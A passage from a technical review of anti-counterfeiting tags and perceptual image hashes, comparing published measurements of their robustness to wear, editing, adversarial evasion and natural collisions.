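| Average Hausdorff | 91.2% | 6.4 points | 6.4% |
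| Procrustes | 58.2% | 39.4 points | 37.3% |
| Hausdorff | 54.9% | 42.7 points | 40.6% |

The stated leads are evidently in percentage points, since the relative improvement from 91.2% to 97.6% is 7.0%. Two of the leads are 2.1 points smaller than those calculated from the paper's accuracies. Wilson and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it does not change the ranking.

### What the 97.6% measures

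The tampering test used simulated patterns and simulated tampering, although the researchers had trained the network that finds the spots on photographs of real particles. The simulator imitated wear by moving each particle at random, with a standard deviation of 5% of the image width in each direction. It imitated tampering by moving the particles by between 3.5% and 10%, tearing the surface along a random line, and filling the gap with new particles at the original density. Some tampered patterns therefore had less random movement than the worn ones, so RAPTOR could not rely on the amount of movement alone.

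The simulated wear was severe. It moved particles by 6.3% of the image width on average, while the average distance from a particle to its nearest neighbour is 5%, or 1/(2√100) for 100 particles in an image-sized square. Many particles therefore ended up closer to another particle's old position than to their own. This probably explains much of the Hausdorff distance's near-chance result, because that measure depends on the single worst pair.

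RAPTOR could also use the sizes of the spots, and the paper describes no simulated change to those. On a real tag, a different focus or damage to a particle might change the size of a spot, which could reduce RAPTOR's lead.

The 97.6% is the share of all decisions that were correct, whether the pattern was worn or tampered with. Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* presents it as the share of tampering detected, but the paper does not give separate false accept and false reject rates. The difference matters because most chips are genuine. If both error rates were 2.4% and one chip in a thousand had been tampered with, RAPTOR would flag about 98 of the 100 tampered chips in a batch of 100,000, along with about 2,400 genuine ones. Only about one flagged chip in 25 would have been tampered with.

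Wilson and colleagues did not test changes optimised against the classifier. They simulated tampering as random tearing and refilling, whereas a real attacker could look for an alteration that RAPTOR misclassifies as wear. They also did not try to copy a pattern physically, although they argue that placing so many particles precisely would be extremely difficult. Outsiders cannot easily run either test on the original system because the researchers have withheld the code for patent and licensing reasons.

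The real particles were on bare silicon, not on a chip package. In its announcement, Purdue called RAPTOR a proof of concept and said the team planned to work with packaging researchers on embedding the particles.

### Damaging and forging paper fingerprints

Researchers have attacked a different optical PUF, the surface of ordinary paper, more directly. The system they attacked photographs a patch of paper under different lighting and calculates which way the surface tilts at each point. It then measures the correlation between this map and the reference, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

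In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Counterfeit Prevention Systems Utilizing Physically Unclonable Surface Features*, Nakra, Rashid and colleagues (2025) first tried to cause false rejects by damaging ten sheets of paper, two for each kind of damage. Undamaged sheets had an average correlation of 0.46 with their references.

| Damage | 5% of the surface | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
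| Sticker | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Ballpoint pen | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Folding the paper and ironing it flat reduced the correlation to 0.02, mainly because the software could no longer align the pictures. At the matching threshold of 0.3 the researchers used in their forgery tests, pen marks on 5% of the surface would usually cause a false reject. A lower threshold would help with scratches and stickers, since sheets with 25% damage of these kinds still matched their references better than unrelated sheets did.

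This fragility comes partly from how the paper is read. Anderson describes a laser-based code for paper that survives creasing, scribbling and even scorching, but it needs expensive scanners at both ends.

The same team then tried to cause false accepts. Their attacker controls the app that photographs the paper, and the server sends the app a score for how similar each submission is to the reference. The attacker never sees the genuine sheet but has scans of 14 other sheets of the same type of paper. The attacker adjusted forged tilt maps in response to the scores and got past the matching threshold in 50% to 100% of trials, depending on the search method. The limit was 11,742 queries, and the fastest search needed 22.

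Earlier studies put the chance of a false accept for such systems at 10⁻¹³ or lower, but that figure applies to unrelated sheets of paper, not to optimised forgeries. The forgery test, however, covered only four reference sheets and relied on the server revealing its scores instead of just accepting or rejecting. Limiting queries would help, but Nakra and colleagues point out that a hundred failures might go unnoticed in a supply chain that checks millions of products.

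The forgeries also existed only as data. Nobody produced paper with the forged surface, and the researchers assumed that nobody could. The attack is therefore a form of injection attack, and it would fail against an inspector who scans the real package with a trusted device.

### Copy-detection patterns

A copy-detection pattern is a cheaper kind of tag. The manufacturer prints a random grid of tiny black and white cells, sometimes inside a QR code, at the limit of the printer's resolution. A counterfeiter has to scan the print and print it again, and both steps lose detail. In the simplest system, the inspector's phone compares a photograph of the print with the template, the digital grid that the manufacturer sent to the printer.

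Machine learning has weakened the protection that copy detection patterns offer. In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) copied patterns printed on two industrial printers. Their attack reconstructs the template from a scan, so a counterfeiter can print from a clean grid instead of a blurred picture. Under some printing conditions, simple similarity measures could not reliably tell the copies from the originals.

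*Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) proposes a defence based on the fact that ink spreads slightly differently in every print, even when the template and the printer are the same. The manufacturer photographs each print at the factory. A neural network then combines that photograph with the template to predict how the genuine print should look through the inspector's camera.

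The researchers tested the defence on copies made with machine learning and printed on the same industrial printer as the originals. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen original scores better than a randomly chosen copy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Reference | AUC with an iPhone XS | AUC with an iPhone 15 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|
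| Template only | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Factory photograph from the other phone | 0.92 to 0.94 | about 0.95 |
| Network's prediction from both | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These results came from patches covering less than 1% of the pattern. With 9% of the pattern, the AUC rose to about 0.999, so a label with glare or damage could still be usable. However, an AUC does not show the system's error rate at a particular matching threshold. The copies reproduced only the template, and the researchers did not test an attacker who tries to imitate the ink of one particular print or to fool the network.

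*Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a print came from the right printer, since every printer leaves small, repeatable marks. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise in a corrupted image. The model receives a noisy version of the template, a scan of the print and a description of each possible printing history. The system picks the description that gives the best noise prediction and rejects the print if that description does not match the genuine printing history.

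In their test, this method falsely rejected 4.2% of genuine prints (12 of 288) and falsely accepted 0.5% of copies (3 of 576). The average of the two rates was 2.3%, compared with 9.1% for an earlier deep-learning method and about 28% for simple similarity measures. The researchers also trained a version without copies that had passed from one printer to the other. In the test, it accepted none of those copies and rejected 2.4% of genuine prints. However, both printers had appeared in its training data, and all the scans came from one scanner.

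The two defences would probably differ most against a dishonest contractor. According to Anderson, the main source of counterfeits by value is overproduction, in which an authorised factory makes more goods than the brand owner ordered. Extra labels made with the genuine template and printer would have the right printer marks, so Atoki and colleagues' method has no evident way to reject them. Checking the labels against the factory photographs could expose them, because their ink would match no enrolled print, but only if the contractor does not also control enrolment.

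Tutt (2026) takes a third approach in *Un modèle mathématique d’impression et d’imagerie pour l’authentification des codes de détection*, based on a mathematical model of printing and imaging, and reports that it detects even the strongest known attacks. Like the other results, this does not show whether the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

### The inspector and the inspection

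A surface pattern protects an object only if somebody checks it. *Security Printing and Seals* distinguishes three levels of inspection. A member of the public or a new cashier makes the primary inspection, often without wanting to find a problem. A trained person with portable equipment makes the secondary one, and the manufacturer's laboratory makes the tertiary one. Forgeries usually pass the first level and almost never the third, so catching them depends mostly on the second, where the cost and bulk of the equipment limit what an inspector can detect. Copy-detection patterns suit this level because a phone can read them, whereas RAPTOR's developers took their pictures with a laboratory microscope at 1,500 times magnification.

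Experience does not make people good at spotting tampering by eye. In a 2006 experiment that Anderson recounts, Sonia Trujillo tampered with nine of 30 food and drug products using simple methods. She asked each of 71 tamper-detection experts to pick the three out of ten products they thought she had altered. They did no better than chance, even though most took longer than the allotted four seconds per product.

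Software can take over the job of judging whether a seal is genuine, but it cannot make a tired inspector scan every container in a port. One solution is a seal that displays a new cryptographic number every minute or so and erases its key if anyone tampers with it. Inspectors have to bring back the current number from each container, which proves they went there.

False rejects also affect how seriously people take an alarm. The seals on truck speed limiters often break during steam cleaning, so drivers know that the police cannot prosecute them on the evidence of a broken seal alone. Printed tags could have a similar problem, because with a false reject rate of 4.2%, a shipment of 10,000 genuine labels would produce about 420 alarms, and staff might soon start to ignore them. An attacker could cause more of these alarms by deliberately damaging genuine packages.

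The tag also has to stay with the object it protects. Nakra and colleagues assume that nobody can separate a product from its packaging, because otherwise a counterfeiter could refill a genuine box. Likewise, a particle pattern on a chip's package identifies the package, and protects the chip inside only if replacing the chip would visibly disturb the pattern.

Automatic inspection can also expose the checks to an attacker. Banknote designers keep some security features secret and reveal them gradually, so forgers have to discover them one at a time. Anderson warns that a thief who steals a vending machine and reads its software gets a complete description of its checks at once. Stealing a tag reader that contains its own classifier would similarly give a black-box attacker white-box access.

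## Changes that make a hash reject the genuine image

Printed tags wear in a supply chain, and image files change in everyday use, such as when websites shrink them to thumbnails or people crop them or add captions. The matching threshold is meant to allow for such changes, so an attacker who wants to cause a false reject has to alter the image enough to cross it.

### How far ordinary edits move a hash

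McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, edited 250,000 photographs from the website Flickr in seven ways and compared the hashes before and after. They tested PDQ, NeuralHash and several others, including pHash, an open-source 64-bit hash that inspired PDQ. These are the average shares of bits that changed:

| Edit | PDQ | NeuralHash | pHash |
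|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression to quality 30 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Enlarging to 150% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Adding a watermark in one corner | 10.3% | 5.5% | 12.3% |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 32.6% | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Adding a black border | 39.5% | 7.6% | 26.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 28.2% | 49.0% |
| None (two unrelated images) | 50.0% | 49.7% | 49.0% |

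Compression and resizing have little effect on these hashes because hashing starts by shrinking the picture, which discards fine detail. Cropping and borders affect PDQ and pHash more because both describe patterns that run across the whole frame. Trimming the edges slightly changes the position and scale of everything within that frame. NeuralHash is more robust to these changes, probably because Apple trained it to give cropped and rescaled copies similar embeddings.

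PDQ's recommended matching threshold is 30 bits, or 11.7% of the hash. Thumbnails differ from the original by 18 bits on average, which is within the threshold. Watermarked copies differ by 26 bits on average, but the standard deviation is about 13 bits, so a substantial minority would fail to match. Cropped copies differ by 83 bits on average, so almost none would match.

Mirroring a picture changes about half the bits of its PDQ or pHash hash, so the new hash matches the original no better than an unrelated picture's would. Both hashes use a discrete cosine transform, which represents the picture as a sum of waves, and each bit records whether one wave's strength is above the median. Half of these waves are symmetrical about the vertical line through the middle of the picture, and mirroring leaves their strength unchanged. In the others, the right side is the mirror image of the left with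 its sign reversed, so mirroring reverses the sign of their strength. Because the median is usually close to zero, this usually flips their bits.

McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024), in *PHASER*, found this alternating pattern in pHash's bits and used it to improve matching. They gave more weight to the bits that stayed reliable across six edits, including mirroring, cropping and a 5-degree rotation. PDQ's average equal error rate fell from 9.0% to 4.7%, and pHash's from 11.2% to 9.0%. The weights suit those six edits but may not help with others.

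A system can also compare several versions of each query. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) includes a variant of PDQ that checks all eight orientations produced by mirroring and quarter turns. Steinebach cites a Microsoft note from June 2023 announcing a PhotoDNA update that handles mirroring and rotation. However, each extra comparison gives an unrelated image another chance to match.

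Small rotations are harder to handle this way because there are so many possible angles. Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash on nearly 1.3 million pictures from ImageNet, a widely used research collection of labelled photographs. Turning a picture by one degree changed more than 5% of the hash bits on average, and turning it by 32 degrees changed more than 30%. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of reused images in a medical data set, tested 50 frames. Every compressed or resized copy met the audit's similarity condition, but only 40 of the frames did after a rotation of 2 degrees, five after 5 degrees and none after 10.

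PhotoDNA is also robust to compression and resizing but sensitive to cropping. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each 400 pixels on its long side. With a matching threshold of 175, more than 99% of the compressed and resized copies matched. None of the copies with the largest crop matched, even though that crop removed less than 5% of the long side. Raising the threshold to 300 recovered 38% of these cropped copies, but 0.6% of the pictures then also matched a different picture.

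Image size also affected these results. A smaller crop left 56% of the cheerleader pictures matching at 175. Cropping the same number of pixels from each of 40,000 other photographs, most of them 640 pixels long, left 95% matching, at least partly because it removed a smaller share of each picture.

### The cost of a more lenient matching threshold

Loosening the matching threshold recovers altered copies but also accepts different pictures with a similar outline. In *MONET* (2026), a project that removed duplicates from a large set of training images, some unrelated pictures had pHash values that differed by one bit. These pictures shared a simple layout, such as a small object on a plain background. Cropping 5% from each side of an image changes about 11 bits of its pHash, so a threshold loose enough to match the cropped copy would also match many such unrelated pairs.

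A threshold chosen from a small test set could be far from the right value. McKeown and colleagues repeatedly sampled photographs and looked for the threshold at which PDQ's two error rates were equal for shrunken copies. With 1,000 photographs per sample, that threshold ranged from 59% to 83% of bits in agreement. Its standard deviation was 6.3 percentage points at that sample size and 0.2 with 100,000 photographs.

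Large databases need an extremely low false accept rate, and at such a rate even the best methods miss many altered copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 21 ways of fingerprinting images, mainly on product photographs, with thresholds that let one unrelated pair in ten million match. The best method recognised 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one whose licence allowed commercial use recognised 65.0%. Even at this strict setting, if comparisons were independent, about one unregistered picture in a hundred would match something in a registry of 100,000. Near-copies in the product catalogue caused most of the false matches.

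### Forgiving compression but noticing a malicious edit

Content authentication checks whether a picture still shows what it originally showed. A court might want to know whether someone changed the number plate in a photograph, or a bank whether someone added a zero to a scanned contract. The hash must tolerate compression, since the file may have passed through a messaging service, but still detect the extra zero.

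*Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey, recommends perceptual hashes for image authentication on the grounds that they are sensitive to minor modifications. That is hard to reconcile with their use for finding altered copies. A single matching threshold can serve both purposes only if every harmless edit changes the hash less than any malicious edit does.

In McKeown and Buchanan's measurements, a watermark that added a logo, some text and a web address changed the NeuralHash by only 5.5% on average, while making a thumbnail changed it by 8.1%. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the watermarked pictures would therefore also reject most of the thumbnails. PDQ hashes changed more for the watermark than for the thumbnail, but the distances overlap too much to tell the two edits apart reliably.

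Smaller edits are even harder to catch. On a scanned page 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of PDQ's 64 by 64 grid is about 31 pixels wide. An added zero 20 pixels wide could fit inside a single cell and would hardly affect the coarse patterns that determine the hash. Recompression alters far more pixels but also has little effect on those patterns.

Part of the problem is that Hamming distance counts the bits that differ regardless of their position. McKeown found that the positions of the changed bits contain useful information about where in the picture a change occurred. Three new distance measures build on this finding by taking position into account. Such measures might help distinguish an edit in one corner from compression across the whole picture.

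Another approach makes the image itself sensitive to tampering. A picture compressed repeatedly with the same JPEG settings eventually stops changing. In *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points*, Si and Lyu (2025) propose publishing that stable version. If someone edits it, compressing it again with the same settings changes the edited blocks and so reveals where the edit is. But resizing the picture or compressing it with other settings would presumably disturb the stable values too, so this method is likely to mistake some harmless changes for tampering.

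Under the content-provenance standard C2PA, a file carries a signed record of its origin and edits. A cryptographic hash confirms that the file has not changed at all. A perceptual hash or an invisible watermark only helps someone find the record after a platform has stripped it from the file. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that the standard forbids using either in place of the cryptographic hash.

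They also found that adding an invisible watermark to an image can stop its perceptual hash from matching, although both are meant to help find the image's record. The watermark pushed the ISCC code, a standardised hash, past its matching threshold for 62.0% of images. A service that uses both would do better to compute the hash after adding the watermark.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

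Ordinary edits are not designed to change a hash. An attacker attempting evasion looks for the perturbation δ that changes the hash most for a given amount of visible change:

maximise D(H(x), H(x + δ)), with the size of δ at most ε.

The attempt succeeds if the distance exceeds the matching threshold τ. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022) instead formulates the problem as finding the least visible change that pushes the distance above τ. Both versions describe the same trade-off between evading the match and keeping the picture recognisable.

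White-box access helps an attacker because a binary hash hides most of their progress. Suppose a bit is 1 because a wave has a strength of 5.2 and the median is 5.0. If the strength falls to 5.1, the bit is still 1, so an attacker who sees only the hash can't tell that it is closer to flipping. A white-box attacker can see how close it is, and can calculate which pixels to change to flip it and which other bits those changes would affect.

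For hashes built on the discrete cosine transform, Jain and colleagues worked out how small a successful perturbation can be. They considered a version of pHash that keeps the wave strengths as numbers and compares them by Euclidean distance. If A is the matrix that turns the shrunken picture into wave strengths, then

‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

so the hash can never move further than the picture does. To exceed a threshold of 1.6, a perturbation must have an ℓ2 size of at least 1.6. Spread over the 32 by 32 grid, that is 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The result guarantees a minimum cost for the attacker, but only for this step of the calculation and only before the numbers become bits.

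A black-box attacker can get close to this minimum with enough queries. In a test on 1,000 pictures, the attack always succeeded, and 96% of the perturbations were no more than twice the minimum size. Two white-box methods that used only the minimum perturbation succeeded on 98.7% and 66.3% of pictures. Jain and colleagues believe that the second method often failed because the smallest perturbation would have made some pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

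A black-box attacker's main difficulty is finding out which changes help. Each query reveals the hash of one altered picture, and the number of queries needed to estimate the best direction of change grows in proportion to the number of pixels. An attacker who runs out of queries has to accept a more visible change or give up. Black-box attacks can therefore succeed much less often than white-box attacks. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports average evasion success rates of 98.6% for white-box attacks and 20.6% for black-box attacks across eight undefended neural-network hashes.

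### The attacks of 2022

Jain and colleagues studied client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks pictures before the messaging app encrypts them. They assumed an attacker who has a picture from the database, knows the matching threshold and can compute the hashes of any number of altered pictures. They tested PDQ, both versions of pHash, and two simpler hashes, aHash and dHash. aHash records whether each cell of a small grid is brighter than the average, and dHash records whether the brightness rises or falls from one cell to the next.

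In ten repetitions, the paper's experiments attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures at four matching thresholds per hash. The attack succeeded on every picture against every hash, except for one picture against aHash, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a success rate above 99.9%.

That rate did not depend on a fixed limit for visible change, since the attack allowed larger perturbations until one worked. At the most lenient thresholds, the shares of pictures that succeeded with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.10 per pixel were lower:

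| Hash | Most lenient threshold | Success within 0.10 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| pHash with numbers instead of bits | 1.6 (Euclidean) | 100.0% |
| dHash | 12 of 64 bits | 95.0% |
| aHash | 7 of 64 bits | 87.2% |
| pHash | 14 of 64 bits | 83.7% |
| PDQ | 90 of 256 bits | 73.3% |

An ℓ2 size of 0.10 per pixel means a typical change of about 25 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Random noise that strong would be easy to see. Jain and colleagues produced smoother changes and considered them imperceptible at this size, based on example pictures and numerical measures of similarity, although PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

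Raising the matching threshold did little to prevent the attack. For PDQ, raising it from 30 to 90 bits did not stop the attack, and the researchers estimated that this change would increase wrongly flagged pictures on WhatsApp from 5 million to 1.6 billion a day. The estimate assumes a database of 100,000 pictures and uses a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion pictures shared a day.

The lower estimate is probably too high. Unrelated PDQ hashes almost never come within 30 or even 70 bits of each other by chance. The false matches at that threshold more likely came from near-duplicates in ImageNet, which the researchers had assumed did not exist. Near-duplicates would also inflate their estimate of 7 million at a threshold of 70 bits. A filter could therefore perhaps use a threshold of 70, which would at least force the attacker to make larger changes.

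Adding altered pictures to the database would not help much either. The researchers attacked each of 100 pictures 50 times from different starting points. For each picture, the resulting hashes differed from one another by roughly the matching threshold, so a database entry for one altered version would often fail to match another.

Struppek and colleagues tested three versions of a white-box attack on NeuralHash, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack succeeded every time when it could change any pixel, 99.95% of the time when it could change only the edges in the picture, and 98.21% of the time when it changed as few pixels as possible. The last version altered 21.5 pixels on average, or 0.017% of the picture.

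In these three tests, an attack succeeded if it changed at least one of the 96 bits. A one-bit change is enough to evade a system that requires identical hashes, but not one that accepts near matches. The researchers therefore repeated the unrestricted attack under stricter conditions, the strictest of which required more than half of the bits to change. The attack still succeeded every time, though the average structural similarity to the original picture fell from 0.9999 to 0.96.

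In *Atkscopes* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported a single method that fools PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash, with higher success rates and fewer rounds than earlier attacks.

### Tests with limits on queries and distortion

Madden and colleagues argued that an attack with unlimited queries and no limit on distortion will always succeed eventually, so its success reveals little. They gave their black-box attacker about 5,000 queries per picture and counted an attempt as a success only if the ℓ2 size stayed below 0.10 per pixel. They tried six attack methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. These are the results of the best method for each hash and required distance:

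| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

PhotoDNA did worst, with four of the six methods succeeding on at least 98% of pictures at the 10% requirement. Madden and colleagues based their main conclusions on the 30% requirement and judged PDQ robust. They also considered NeuralHash robust under realistic limits, but that is generous because it failed on more than a quarter of pictures. The rates are also imprecise because the test used only 100 pictures, so a single success is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

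Madden and colleagues attribute the low rates to hashes responding erratically to tiny changes. To work out how to alter the image, the attacker changes it slightly and measures how the hash responds. A change that is too small flips no bits, while a larger one may flip several at once without giving the attacker much information about which alteration would work best. Madden and colleagues calculate that this noise can be more than 10,000 times as strong as the signal the attacker is looking for. They also propose a defence that adds to the noise by flipping some bits at random.

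This protection weakens as the attacker makes more queries, because averaging many measurements reduces random error. With 1,600 times as many queries, the error could fall to a fortieth of its original size. The protection also does little against a white-box attacker, who can see the numbers used to compute the bits and does not need to estimate the direction from the hash.

### Whether the studies contradict each other

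Jain and colleagues call these hashes highly vulnerable, while Madden and colleagues call earlier criticism unjustified. The two groups based these conclusions on tests that differ in several ways.

| Test | Attacker | Share of bits that had to change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ, Jain and colleagues | Black-box, up to 8 million queries | More than 35% | 73% within 0.10 per pixel |
| PDQ, Madden and colleagues | Black-box, about 5,000 queries | 30% | 1% within 0.10 per pixel |
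| NeuralHash, Struppek and colleagues | White-box | More than 50% | 100%, no fixed distortion limit |
| NeuralHash (newer version), Madden and colleagues | Black-box, about 5,000 queries | 30% | 28% within 0.10 per pixel |

For PDQ, the two studies differ mainly in the number of queries they allowed. Both used the same distortion limit, and Jain and colleagues even required a larger change to the hash. Jain and colleagues' attack could make up to 1,600 times as many queries as Madden and colleagues' attack, a difference the latter acknowledge, although most pictures needed far fewer than the maximum. The results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about how many queries a real attacker can make.

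Whether a limit of 5,000 queries makes sense depends on where the hash runs. An attacker with a copy of the software can make millions of queries without anyone noticing. PDQ's code is public, so attackers can see how it works and query it without limit. A limit of 5,000 makes more sense for a secret hash on a company's server, provided that the server returns the full hash, but it is far too high for a login screen.

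The attack's success also depends on the matching threshold. The best attack succeeded on 64% of pictures when it had to change 10% of the hash bits, but on only 10% of pictures when it had to change 20% of the bits. PDQ's recommended threshold is 11.7%, so the success rate there is probably closer to 64%. With only 5,000 queries, an attacker might therefore evade a typical PDQ filter about half the time.

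Two distance measures used to compare PhotoDNA hashes can disagree badly. Users most often compare the hash's 144 numbers by Euclidean distance, according to Steinebach, but Madden and colleagues describe using the Hamming distance between 1,152-bit codes. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so a change of one flips all eight bits, whereas a change from 0 to 128 flips only one.

If all 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash rose by one, the Euclidean distance would be √144 = 12, far below a matching threshold of 150. Yet about a quarter of the bits would change, assuming the numbers were evenly spread between 0 and 255. This probably explains why resizing changed at least 10% of PhotoDNA's bits for 99% of pictures in Madden and colleagues' tests, while nearly all of Steinebach's resized copies matched. The attack's 92% success rate therefore does not show how often a PhotoDNA filter would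 miss the altered picture. Madden and colleagues also cite an earlier attack by Prokos and colleagues that reached 90% with about 30,000 queries and twice the distortion, but they list it under the same 30% requirement.

The distortion limit also excludes some of the simplest ways to evade a hash, such as rotating or cropping the picture. When Madden and colleagues dropped the limit and rotated 1,000 pictures by random angles, at least 30% of the hash bits changed for every picture with PDQ and PhotoDNA, and for 96% of pictures with NeuralHash. These edits require no queries and no knowledge of the hash, and a defence against only small perturbations would not stop them.

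## Different images that produce the same hash

Rotating or cropping a picture can stop it from matching its own reference image, but will almost never make it match someone else's. An attacker who wants a false accept needs a collision or near-collision. The difficulty depends on how freely the attacker can choose the two images.

### Which problem an impostor has to solve

Finding any two different images with equal hashes is the easiest task, because the attacker can choose both. Finding an image that matches one given reference, which cryptographers call a second-preimage attack, is much harder. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) describes a form in which the attacker makes small changes to a harmless image until it has the same hash as a harmful one, or the reverse. An attacker who has the reference's hash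 but not the picture must carry out a preimage attack. All these tasks become easier if the two hashes only have to be within the matching threshold.

To fool an authenticator, an impostor has to find an image within the matching threshold of one particular reference, which the impostor often doesn't know. A collision between two strangers' pictures doesn't help unless one of them is enrolled. Most published tests require the altered image to still look like the original. The impostor's task is easier in this respect, because nobody looks at the picture submitted to an automatic login, so it can look like anything.

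### The birthday calculation

A collection of M images forms M(M − 1)/2 pairs. If two randomly chosen images have equal hashes with probability α, the expected number of colliding pairs is

M(M − 1)/2 × α.

*Knots, black holes, databases, and birthdays* (2026) proves that this holds for any kind of fingerprint, however unevenly its values are distributed. The name comes from a puzzle in which 23 people form 253 pairs, which gives a better than even chance that two of them share a birthday.

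For an ideal 96-bit hash, α is 2⁻⁹⁶. A collection of 2¹⁶ (65,536) images forms about 2³¹ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is 2³¹ × 2⁻⁹⁶ = 2⁻⁶⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. A collision becomes likely only at around 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion.

If one reference is fixed, M images give only M comparisons, so finding an exact match to its 96-bit code takes about 2⁹⁶ images on average. Accepting codes that differ from the reference in at most two bits reduces this to about 2⁸⁴ images, because 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 codes then count as a match.

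Researchers can also work in reverse, estimating α from the number of collisions in a sample. The hash's effective length for that kind of image is then −log₂ α, the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often. *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) describes counting coincidences as the natural way to estimate this kind of entropy.

### Collisions that nobody planned

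Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched for natural collisions, which occur without anyone altering an image to force a match. They used the CelebA celebrity photographs from their PhotoDNA test described earlier, four blurred versions of those photographs, and an equally large set of pictures without people from the PASS collection. They ran the hash functions without using any knowledge of how the functions work. They did not count a colliding pair as a false match if they could not tell whether the two pictures were really different.

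These are their results for NeuralHash, counting only exactly equal hashes:

| Images | Collisions between different images | Images hashed before the first one | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | – | – |
| Faces, no blur | 12 | about 70,000 | 30.7 bits |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | about 38,000 | 30.6 bits |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 6 | about 70,000 | 31.9 bits |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | about 6,200 | 27.2 bits |
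| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | about 3,100 | 26.0 bits |

The first collision between unblurred faces therefore appeared after about 2¹⁶ images, compared with about 2⁴⁸ for an ideal hash of the same length. The newer version of NeuralHash also produced 12 collisions on unblurred faces but did worse on blurred ones, with 50 collisions for light blur and more than 1,000 for heavy blur. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

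The computer-vision company Roboflow reported two natural exact collisions in NeuralHash in *neuralhash collisions* (2021), five years before Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who describe their work as the first to demonstrate any. Roboflow found them by hashing 1.43 million ImageNet photographs. One pair showed a nail and a ski, the other a hatchet and a nematode worm, and both had plain backgrounds. Plain backgrounds also caused the false matches that *MONET* found with pHash.

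The ImageNet photographs form about one trillion pairs, so two collisions correspond to an effective length of about 39 bits. (Roboflow gives two trillion, which counts each pair twice.) By this measure, two faces are about 300 times as likely to collide as two ImageNet photographs. At the ImageNet rate, a set of 202,599 images would produce only 0.04 collisions on average, so the absence of collisions among the pictures without people is no evidence that NeuralHash comes close to 96 effective bits on such pictures.

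For PhotoDNA, the researchers counted near-collisions between unblurred faces because they expected its long codes to match exactly only for identical pictures. With the matching threshold at a Euclidean distance of 175, the first false match appeared after 2^14.6 images, or about 25,000. With the threshold at 150, it appeared after about 2^17 images, or 131,000. The effective lengths were therefore 29 and 34 bits, although the code has 1,152 bits. The 34-bit figure comes from a single false match, so it could easily be off by several bits.

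Steinebach had found no false matches below a distance of 200 and suggested a threshold between 150 and 175 as a good compromise. The two results are compatible because his larger test compared only 96 million pairs (600 randomly chosen photographs against a collection of 160,000), while the face photographs form about 20 billion. At the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for a threshold of 175, 96 million pairs would give 0.16 false matches on average, so Steinebach would probably have found none even if all his pictures had been faces.

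### Why faces use so few of the bits

Part of the explanation is that some bits have nearly the same value for most faces. If bit i is 1 for a share pᵢ of the images, two images agree in that bit with probability

pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)².

Two randomly chosen images agree on a bit with probability 0.5 if the bit is 1 in half of all images, but with probability 0.68 if it is 1 in 80% of them, so the uneven bit is less useful for telling images apart. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sampled 30,000 pictures without people and found that every NeuralHash bit was 1 in between 35% and 65% of them. On unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces 61 did. Bits inside the range can still be uneven, since a truly even bit would almost always be within one percentage point of 50% in a sample of 30,000.

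This unevenness explains only a small part of the loss. The researchers calculate that if the bits were uneven but independent, the first collision between unblurred faces would take about 2^43.5 images, which corresponds to an effective length of about 86 bits. The measured length was 31 bits, so the remaining loss of about 55 bits must come from dependence between bits.

The researchers also measured this dependence directly by checking how often two bits of the same hash agree. Independent bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 agree about half the time. On unblurred faces, 14% of bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% on pictures without people and 48% on heavily blurred faces. The collisions are better evidence of dependence than these percentages, which overstate it somewhat because two independent bits that are each 1 for 80% of faces also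 agree 68% of the time.

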